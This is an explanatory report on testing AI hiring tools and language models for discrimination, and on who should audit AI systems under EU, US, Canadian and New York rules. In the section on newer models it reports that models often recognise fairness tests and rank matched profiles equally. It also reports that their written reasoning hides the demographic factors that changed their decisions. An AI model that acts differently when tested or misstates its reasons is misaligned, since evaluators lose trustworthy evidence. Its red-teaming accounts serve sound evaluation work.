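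In EU law, a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is objectively justified, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Intent is irrelevant. This matters for AI decisions because, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), they probably cause indirect discrimination by accident more often than on purpose. Statistics alone don't prove discrimination, but they can be enough for a court to presume it, and the employer then has to prove otherwise. The American test of job-relatedness and business necessity requires broadly similar evidence.

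The career-break penalty has an uncontroversial aim, which is to find people who will do the job well. To test whether the penalty is an appropriate way to do that, the employer could check whether current staff who had taken breaks perform worse than those who hadn't. If they don't, the justification fails at this point.

If people with career breaks do perform slightly worse, the reviewer looks for a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose the provider builds a second version of the tool that ignores career breaks, and each version selects 170 applicants from the same pool of 1,000. Recruiters who can't see the scores judge 119 of the first version's choices suitable (70%) and 117 of the second's (69%). The impact ratio for women rises from 0.70 with the first version to 0.91 with the second. The difference of two suitable applicants could easily be due to chance, so the provider would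 struggle to argue that penalising career breaks is necessary.

The decision is harder when the alternative is clearly a little worse, say 66% instead of 70%. Under the Justice Department's reading of US law, an alternative counts only if it works equally well, so the employer could keep the original tool. Someone who gives more weight to the women's lost interviews would accept the four-point drop. The reviewer can measure the tradeoff, but the people responsible for the product have to make the decision and should sign their names to it.

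Companies sometimes justify a system solely by its efficiency. In the French case, Meta argued that its system simply shows adverts to the people most likely to be interested, as a sports brand does when it advertises in a sports magazine. Napolitano replies that efficiency is itself a choice about fairness. Meta's comparison also overlooks the stakes, because someone who misses a job advert can lose the chance of a job, which is more serious than missing an advert for running shoes.

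Searching for alternative versions of the tool requires access to its development, so outsiders such as Bommasani's team couldn't do it. Probably nobody else will try other versions if the provider doesn't do so before release.

### The draft European standard

The AI Act requires providers to look for bias but doesn't specify a measure or an acceptable ratio. A technical standard, prEN 18283, is meant to supply the method. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing it at the Commission's request and opened a draft for public comment in October 2026. Companies won't have to use the standard, but once the EU has formally adopted it, those that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

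According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, the provider chooses a measure and justifies it, then sets its tolerances before testing. The provider records all this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that a system can't do well on every measure at once, and makes the provider responsible for showing that the system is acceptable.

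For the screening tool, one entry in such a profile might look like this, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The tool puts forward fewer women because of career breaks |
| Groups | Women and men; women over 40 as a combined group |
| Measure | Impact ratio for each position, at cut-offs of 60, 70 and 80 |
| Why this measure | The employer has no reliable record of how rejected applicants would have performed |
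| Tolerance | At least 0.85, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 0.75 |
| If there is too little data | Report the range, make no claim of a pass, and test again after 1,000 more applications |

The rule about fixing tolerances in advance is the most useful part because it prevents a provider from calculating ten measures and publishing the one that came out best. A provider can still set a generous tolerance, so the strength of the standard will depend on whether authorities challenge weak justifications.

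Tests of the data and the system's output are mandatory, which goes beyond the wording of Article 10, but tests of real-world outcomes are only recommended. An employer's tool could therefore get acceptable results on the mandatory tests even if recruiters interview hardly any of the women it selects.

The draft's scope is also awkwardly worded. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, summarises the scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. A provider that deliberately penalises career breaks might argue that the resulting gap is wanted and therefore out of scope. The requirement to start from the Charter's list makes this argument hard to defend, but clearer wording would rule it out.

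Before the draft appeared, Davis and Schmidt (2025) doubted in *Standardised bias* that standards bodies could do this job. They expected a standard either too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems, and asked what right technical committees have to settle moral questions that lawmakers left open. The draft avoids rigidity by letting providers choose their own measures, but this also leaves the moral questions to the companies. Davis and Schmidt concede that criticising this arrangement is easier than finding a better one within the Act.

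This makes it more important who takes part in drafting the standards. The European Trade Union Confederation proposed ways to reduce bias after seeing a working draft in March, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

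Napolitano's main objection is that even when a provider has followed the standard, only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Applicants therefore have no right to learn in advance which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it considers acceptable. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination would have to challenge the decision without knowing that the provider had already measured a ratio of 0.86 and counted it as a pass.

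## Testing language models for unequal treatment

A reviewer can calculate selection rates for any system that makes yes-or-no decisions about people whose groups are known. Much of what a language model produces doesn't fit this pattern. The screening tool writes an explanation beside each score, and a general chatbot may draft a cover letter or advise on a rent dispute. If one user gets a slightly less encouraging letter than another, the reviewer has no selection rates to compare.

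People also rarely tell a chatbot their race or sex. It may infer these from a name, a dialect or the language they write in, and nobody records what it inferred. The chatbot may also treat its own users unequally. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an early OpenAI study of whether ChatGPT answers people differently according to their first names, calls fairness towards users "first-person fairness". It points out that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. With hundreds of millions of users, small differences could reinforce stereotypes without any single user noticing. The researchers could compare the answers to one message under two names, but they couldn't replay a whole conversation, because a different first answer might lead the user to write a different second message.

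### The matched-pair test

The usual solution is a matched-pair test. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious applications that differed only in a signal such as the applicant's name. With a language model it is much cheaper, and a reviewer can do it in five steps:

1. Write realistic cases, or take real ones and remove the names.
2. Make two versions of each case and change only the signal of group membership. Use many names per group, because any one name also hints at age, class or nationality.
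3. Run each version several times in separate sessions, since the answers vary.
4. Compare the scores. For free text, ask graders who can't see the names to rate something specific, such as whether the advice recommends negotiating for higher pay.
5. Calculate the average difference within pairs, and its uncertainty.

Suppose the provider of the screening tool makes two copies of each of 400 résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The provider scores each copy five times, averages the scores, and counts how many averages reach the interview cut-off of 80. These numbers are invented.

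| | Man's name: 80 or more | Man's name: below 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name: 80 or more | 70 | 6 |
| Woman's name: below 80 | 18 | 306 |

The copies with men's names pass 88 times (22%) and those with women's names 76 times (19%), a gap of 3 percentage points. Only the 24 résumés where the name changes the result provide evidence about the gap's direction. Of these, 18 pass only with a man's name and 6 only with a woman's. If names had no consistent effect, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

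In the n = 400 pairs, b = 18 résumés pass only with a man's name and c = 6 pass only with a woman's. The gap is (b − c)/n, or 3 points, and its standard error is √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n, or about 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. If 400 men and 400 women with different résumés had passed at the same two rates, the gap would not have been significant (z would be about 1). Pairing helps because it removes the differences between résumés, which are usually far larger than any effect of the name.

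The impact ratio here is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the provider still can't justify the gap by differences in qualifications, because both copies of each résumé list the same ones. However, this test would miss a penalty for career breaks, since both copies contain the same break, so the provider also needs the comparison of real applicants.

### Telling bias from noise

A reviewer also needs to know how much the scores vary when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose she tests names from six groups and measures the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. The fair comparison is with the gap between the highest and lowest scores from six runs of an identical résumé. If she uses only two runs, even an unbiased model will look biased, because six random numbers usually spread out more than two do. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026) calculates that,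 when there is no bias, the six-group gap will be about 2.25 times as large as the two-run gap on average. An earlier draft of the paper used the two-run comparison and interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias.

The pairs must also stay matched. In one part of the experiment in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), applicants with Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the two groups had been given different applications. When the researchers compared matched applications, the gap shrank to 0.01 points.

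If a test finds no unequal treatment, the reviewer should check that the test was able to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by planting artificial gaps in their data. They recovered a gap of half a place in a ranking almost exactly, but couldn't reliably detect a gap of a tenth of a place.

### What realistic context brings out

A test on simplified cases can be falsely reassuring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked commercial and open models whether to interview candidates whose details signalled that they were Black or white, male or female. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In the simplified version of the test, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

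The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Adding Meta's details produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in the interview rates of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before they answered removed their gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

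The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones, and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. Even when résumés were anonymous, models favoured candidates who listed an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those who listed one at Georgetown or Emory.

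The models' explanations revealed none of this. Changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A provider therefore can't check the screening tool for bias by reading its one-line explanations.

### Results from newer models

More recent studies mostly find small gaps, few of which favour white people or men. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications each for entry-level American jobs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that economists had measured at large US employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from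 March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. The study is weak evidence that bias has reversed since 2023, because it tested only one model from that time. The finding that newer models show no pro-white gap is better supported, because it holds for all thirteen.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on job applications, loan applications and emergency room cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias by name, including between Indian surnames associated with different castes. Morla and colleagues, however, found a small effect in hiring, with white men's names scoring lowest.

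These results are encouraging, but they don't refute Karvonen and Marks's findings. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts without an employer's own details, and the older models had also looked fair in that setting. A provider would have to repeat the test with each client's job description and instructions to know how its own tool behaves.

The models also often recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran listed one profile under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterwards about the purpose of such a request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They offered this explanation only 2% of the time when the profiles also differed in quality. The models also gave equal ranks to profiles that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may simply reflect identical content. In either case, a list of matched profiles reveals little about how a model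 treats real applicants, so a reviewer should mix the matched versions in with ordinary applications.

The order in which candidates were listed affected their ranking about as much as their names did. Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place, and Roy and colleagues found similar sensitivity to order when models chose between two résumés. An employer that asks a tool to compare finalists should shuffle them and ask again.

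### Salaries, summaries and dialect

A tool that is fair in one output may be unfair in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. They asked five older models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a recommendation, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimated salary was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The suggested jobs tilted only slightly towards managerial roles for men. So a model might favour women for interviews, as many did in Gao and colleagues' test, and still suggest paying them less.

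However, the male and female versions differed in wording as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in the men's and "empathetic" in the women's. In a further experiment on 300 résumés, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The "male" wording raised the salary in all eight combinations tested, while the name, title and pronouns did so in four. An employer could reasonably value decisiveness, so the effect of the name is the clearer evidence of unequal treatment.

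Averages can also hide the effect of changing a name. In *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote nearly a million résumé summaries. The facts stayed largely stable when the name changed, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions shifted in both directions instead of consistently disadvantaging one group. In the invented table above, 40 reversals each way would give a gap of zero even though the result changed for 80 of the 400 résumés. A reviewer should report the number of reversals next to the average and compare it with the number that occur when the name stays the same.

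Developers may also have worked hardest on reducing bias in response to names. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), earlier research found that models such as GPT-4 described African Americans positively when a prompt stated their race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a larger bias when a model compares texts directly. It measured which stereotypes models associate with a text, but not whether those stereotypes affect actual decisions. Dialect is also harder to test than names, because changing it means rewriting the text. Speakers of both dialects should check that the two versions mean the same thing.

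### Red-teaming for bias

A matched-pair test can detect only the kinds of unequal treatment that someone has thought to test for. Red-teamers can help find what to test. If a tester notices that the screening tool praises a candidate's "warmth" only when the name is a woman's, a fairness reviewer can run a few hundred pairs to see whether this is a pattern.

Software can do part of the search for unequal treatment. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues used a survey of how Americans spend their time to generate everyday dilemmas, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. GPT-5.4 played 20 invented people from each racial, gender or political group and chose between two actions as each person. If the groups chose alike, the researchers had the model write a new dilemma, up to three times. This produced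 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed.

Like other red-team counts, this number doesn't show how common the flaw is. Some cases probably arose by chance, because the researchers didn't correct for repeated attempts. The patterns across cases are more convincing. In 20 dilemmas that offered a formal or an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian characters. An AI agent that made the same assumption about a real user might text a childcare provider when it should have booked through the official website.

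The researchers then asked 500 American adults which cases most deserved a review. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another thought it was realistic. People can miss a stereotype they share, so it's risky to let one person decide which findings count.

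### Singapore's challenge

Testers from different countries notice different stereotypes. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts first agreed on the kinds of bias that mattered most in each country, then tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The Indian experts added caste to the list, and the South Koreans added physical appearance.

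The participants acted as ordinary users, not attackers, and worked in both English and a regional language. They flagged 2,209 responses, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. A single prompt was enough in 86% of the successful cases. An online round with 308 participants from seven countries produced another 1,887.

Models were particularly likely to give biased answers to questions that sounded like compliments, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people or which Chinese city is the richest. A tester from elsewhere might not think to ask about provinces, or might not recognise the stereotype in the answer.

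Regional languages accounted for 69% of the successes and English for 31%. This suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English, though IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the split. Comparing success rates would also require the number of attempts in each language. Still, a test only in English would have missed the biased answers that models gave in Thai or Hindi. An employer that uses the screening tool in Malaysia would need testers who read Malay and know what a local surname or school suggests about an applicant. The 2026 challenge involved more than 80 participants from 14 countries, but it tested for data leaks instead of bias.

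### Overcorrection and differences that matter

The gaps in favour of Black and female candidates may be the result of overcorrection. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove the bias in their training data first pushed models too far the other way, and that newer methods have brought them closer to neutral. They didn't test this explanation. They regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment, so a provider that limits only how far women may fall behind men would miss failures that favour women.

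A model can also treat people alike when it should not. A tool that gave every résumé a score of 75 would pass every matched-pair test but be useless. Roy and colleagues therefore varied the qualifications as well as the names, and had fifteen experts check which version of a résumé should be rated higher. Numerical scores generally reflected the differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements did. The provider of the screening tool could run a similar test by removing a required licence from 100 résumés and checking that their scores fall.

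Sometimes group membership is relevant. A chatbot that gives a pregnant woman the same advice about a medicine as a man could do serious harm. A tool used in US federal hiring has to account for veterans' preference. The test set should therefore include pairs where the right answer changes as well as pairs where it stays the same. If developers train a model only on pairs where the answer stays the same, it may learn to ignore personal details that are relevant.

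### The dispute over political even-handedness

The US government requires language models sold to federal agencies to be politically neutral. The rules come from a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and the memo that implements it, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

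Agencies must write these principles into new contracts for language models, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Vendors must supply basic documentation and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also request information on red-teaming for bias or the results of tests with paired political prompts.

Supporters can argue that officials and the public will rely on these models, and that a developer shouldn't be able to insert its own politics into government work. They also have some evidence of a political slant. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises a Washington Post analysis which found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47%, and never gave only right-leaning views. Such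 figures depend heavily on which issues the testers choose and who labels the answers.

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that the standards are too vague to follow and that no language model can be perfectly accurate. It asked the government to require "commercially reasonable" efforts instead. The standards also require someone to decide what counts as ideology. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, wrote a contract clause whose first draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma" that models may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). People who see those policies as a remedy for discrimination would consider this a partisan judgement in its own right.

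GSA revised the draft, but companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections, some to the unbiased AI principles, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. According to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, the agency issued the clause anyway, with some of the changes industry had requested and an effective date of 19 October. The Pentagon followed with guidance for its own buyers that month (Harper, 2026).

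Political bias is hard to test partly because political prompts don't make good matched pairs. A reviewer can make two copies of a résumé equally strong, but two political claims may not be equally true. A model that writes a persuasive case for a higher minimum wage and refuses to write one against it is plainly slanted. But a model that gave equal support to the claims that human activity is warming the climate and that it isn't would fail the truth-seeking principle. Someone has to decide which questions are matters of fact, and the two sides often disagree about that.

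It's easier to test whether a model treats people differently because of their politics. A reviewer can submit two copies of a résumé, one listing volunteer work for a Republican campaign and the other for a Democratic campaign, or pose the same question about tax deadlines as a conservative user and as a liberal user. The right answer is the same in both versions, so a consistent difference is a flaw whichever side it favours.

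## Who should carry out the reviews

The people who build a system usually know where it is most likely to fail, but a bad review can delay their own release. Outsiders have less to lose by reporting problems, but they have to learn an unfamiliar system in a few weeks, often without seeing how it works inside. An independent evaluator is a reviewer who neither built the system nor answers to those who did. Few reviewers fit that description completely, since even an outside testing firm may want the developer to hire it again.

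The table compares the main candidates under typical arrangements, though a contract can change most of the entries.

| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Expertise | Cost to the provider | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | None | Full | Knows the design and shares its blind spots | Staff time | Management decides |
| Separate internal team | Some, depending on whom it reports to | Nearly full | Testing skill, knowledge of the company's products | Salaries | Management decides |
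| Hired outside firm | Moderate, because the client pays | Whatever the contract allows | Specialist | Fees | Usually needs the client's consent |
| Government institute | High towards the company, lower towards its own government | By agreement, sometimes deep | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks | Staff time | Usually its own decision, within the agreement |
| Academics and civil society | High | Often only the public product | Varied, including law and social science | Little or nothing | High, unless they signed it away |
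| The public, through a contest | High for participants, lower for a paid organiser | The public interface | Uneven, but there are thousands of people | Prizes and organisation | The organiser decides |
| People the system affects | High | Their own experience of it | First-hand knowledge of the harm | Modest payments | Free to describe their own cases |

### Matching reviewers to tasks

The development team should run the tests that need repeating after every change, such as scoring pairs of résumés that differ only in a name. It is also best placed to build less discriminatory versions of the tool. But if the same people decide what counts as a failure, they will be judging their own work.

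A separate internal team can attack the system with nearly full access and apply lessons from one product to the next. Its independence depends mostly on who it reports to, because a team whose boss is also responsible for the launch date is not independent in practice. Outsiders may still distrust its results. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) attributes this partly to differences in how organisations run internal audits and partly to how rarely they share the results.

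Hired firms know attacks that have worked on other clients' systems. In a fairness review, they can recalculate the impact ratios from the raw application records, which takes a competent statistician a few days. A firm that receives only a summary table can check the arithmetic, but not whether the provider left some applicants out.

Government institutes are most useful for reviewing weapons and cyberattack risks, where some of the relevant knowledge is secret. They are unlikely to spend time on a résumé-scoring tool. Most of them also cannot stop a system's release. Of the ten AI safety institutes and similar offices that a speaker on Lawfare counted, only the EU AI Office was a regulator.

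Academics and campaign groups can ask questions that no client would pay to have answered, such as whether the same people get rejected everywhere. The pymetrics study shows what such reviews can achieve when a vendor hands over its data and gives up any right to edit the results.

A contest works well for finding attacks that anyone might try. For example, the provider of the screening tool could invite the public to get an invented, unqualified applicant past the cut-off of 80. But participants can't see real applicants' records, so a contest is a poor way to measure selection rates.

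People the system affects can contribute most at the start, when reviewers list the harms, and at the end, when someone has to judge whether a gap is justified. Subject experts cannot fully replace them. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), one developer of an AI therapy product said that psychologists had helped design it, but that users were often confused or dissatisfied when the AI sent them standard psychological questionnaires.

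A small provider can't afford all seven. For the screening tool, a sensible minimum might be nightly automated tests run by the developers, two outside testers for a week, an outside statistician with access to the raw records, and a paid afternoon with half a dozen recent job-seekers. At least one of them should have had a career break, and at least one should use assistive software.

### How organisations weaken their own red teams

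Ren and her colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming of generative AI or closely related work. Eleven described red-teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four described it as starting just before release. By then, a flaw in the basic design is expensive to fix, and managers may not want to hear about it.

On the fifth day of an exercise, one tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into a weather-forecasting system and paused the sensors that fed it. The defenders had no remedy because the weakness lay in the architecture. Managers had earlier liked the team's invented disaster stories and considered using them for promotion, but after the break-in they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

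Both of these testers worked for outsourcing firms, so hiring outsiders does not remove the pressure. A contract can reduce it by letting the client halt a test that endangers people or live systems, but not because of what the testers are finding.

Some organisations aimed only for what regulators would check. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

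Testers also lacked standing. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A tester said that people who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines. Most companies offered no psychological support to staff who spent their days looking at violent or sexual output. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting this exposure and providing recovery services.

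The study explains how these pressures work but can't show how common they are. The researchers recruited through social networks and asked interviewees to suggest others, which tends to find people with similar experiences. Most interviewees were in their twenties, more than half had under a year's experience, and five were university researchers. Only one was a product manager, so the study has little evidence from the people who would have had to pay for the fixes. The keyword lists reflect Chinese rules on content. A company elsewhere would aim for a different minimum, perhaps an impact ratio just above 0.8.

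### When providers may assess themselves

European law leaves most of this work to the provider. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers do this themselves for every use in Annex III except biometrics. The provider of the screening tool would examine its own documentation and quality controls, then sign a declaration that the tool complies.

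A provider of a biometric system may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied the official technical standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise the assessment must involve a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a member state to do such checks. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product, which for many medical devices already involves a notified body.

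The Act's recitals justify self-assessment by pointing out that existing certifiers have experience with product safety, while many AI risks are of a different kind. This is a reasonable argument for a transitional period, because a certifier experienced with lifts and pacemakers may not know how to judge a hiring tool. But if providers never need outside assessors, few firms will have a reason to train them. Article 43 doesn't bar a provider from hiring an independent evaluator, and a large employer could refuse to buy a tool that hasn't been independently evaluated.

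Canada requires more outside review of its federal systems. Departments must get an expert review of any system at impact Level II or above, and publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. At Level IV, the review must involve at least two experts. The experts can come from universities, other government bodies, non-profit groups or a contracted firm, so a department can still choose and pay its own reviewer, although publication puts that reviewer's reputation at stake.

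### Outside evaluators for the most capable models

For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU has a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to having both their own staff and independent external evaluators test a model. The external evaluators need expertise in the risk, sound security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets.

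Appendix 3.5 of the code lets a company skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, which requires, among other things, that it score no higher on relevant benchmarks. This mainly helps companies releasing smaller versions of existing models. The second is when the company searched early for an evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

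The exception for a failed search is the weaker of the two, because a company that offers a low fee and unattractive terms may well get no applicants, and the code doesn't say what counts as a fair offer. Still, without the exception, a shortage of evaluators could hold up every release.

The terms for evaluators who take part are fairly generous. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period for most risks. Evaluators should also get adequate computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission, since it could otherwise train the next model on the test questions.

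The code gives discrimination much less attention. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists non-discrimination only among further matters to consider, so a company may never ask an outside evaluator to check for discrimination.

### New York City's paid auditors

New York City's bias audit law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. Employers must publish an independent audit of their hiring tool each year and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarises. The employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The city's rules disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial stake in either company, but they allow the audit fee.

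Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers soon after the law took effect, and they found audit reports from only 18.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that it considers exempt, or is ignoring the law.

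Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but this doesn't show that hiring tools in New York are fair, because an employer that sees a bad result can then conclude that the law doesn't apply to it and not publish the audit. Suppose 60 of 100 audited tools pass and 40 fail. If employers publish every pass but only one in ten failures, the public will see 64 audits, 94% of them passes.

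The audits can also be thin. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who works from a client's spreadsheet will charge less than one who insists on running the tool, and the client chooses between them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also identified problems with the reliability of the data and with which groups the tests include. They work for Eticas, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but their complaint about coverage is easy to check. The required tests cover sex and race or ethnicity but not age or disability.

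In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city agency had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has promised improvements. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

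New York's experience is poor evidence on whether payment biases auditors, because so few employers published audits, and the city checked so little, that the law would have worked poorly even if every auditor had been honest. Better evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

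The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money alone mattered. A city could still copy all the changes by charging employers a fee, assigning auditors from a list and recalculating a sample of the ratios.

### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who test a company's AI system uninvited may lose their accounts or be threatened with a lawsuit. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, for example, they have to ask it to, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research, and that they protect the researchers' accounts from suspension.

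Account protection is harder to provide, because a researcher and a criminal can type identical requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Vetting would make the protection harder to abuse, but it would exclude some amateurs who are good at finding jailbreaks.

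Measure 3.5 of the EU code includes a version of this protection. Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their released models and may not retaliate, legally or technically, over the testing or its publication. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

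The promise covers evaluators to whom the company has granted access. It does not clearly help a stranger with an ordinary account, or anyone testing a hiring tool. American researchers who test hiring sites have some protection from a 2020 federal court decision, Sandvig v. Barr. The researchers in that case wanted to create fake profiles to look for discrimination, and the court concluded that breaking a website's terms of service would not by itself be a crime under the main federal computer-hacking law. The site could still delete the profiles or sue for breach of contract. A provider that wants outside scrutiny can solve most of these problems by publishing rules for testers and promising not to take action against those who comply.

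### Whether outside testing should be compulsory

In the United States, outside testing of the most capable models is still largely voluntary at the federal level. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework, requested by an executive order of 2 June, for measuring how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. Companies can decline to take part (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

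On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it provides for four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards. The administration was considering whether to make the accord binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

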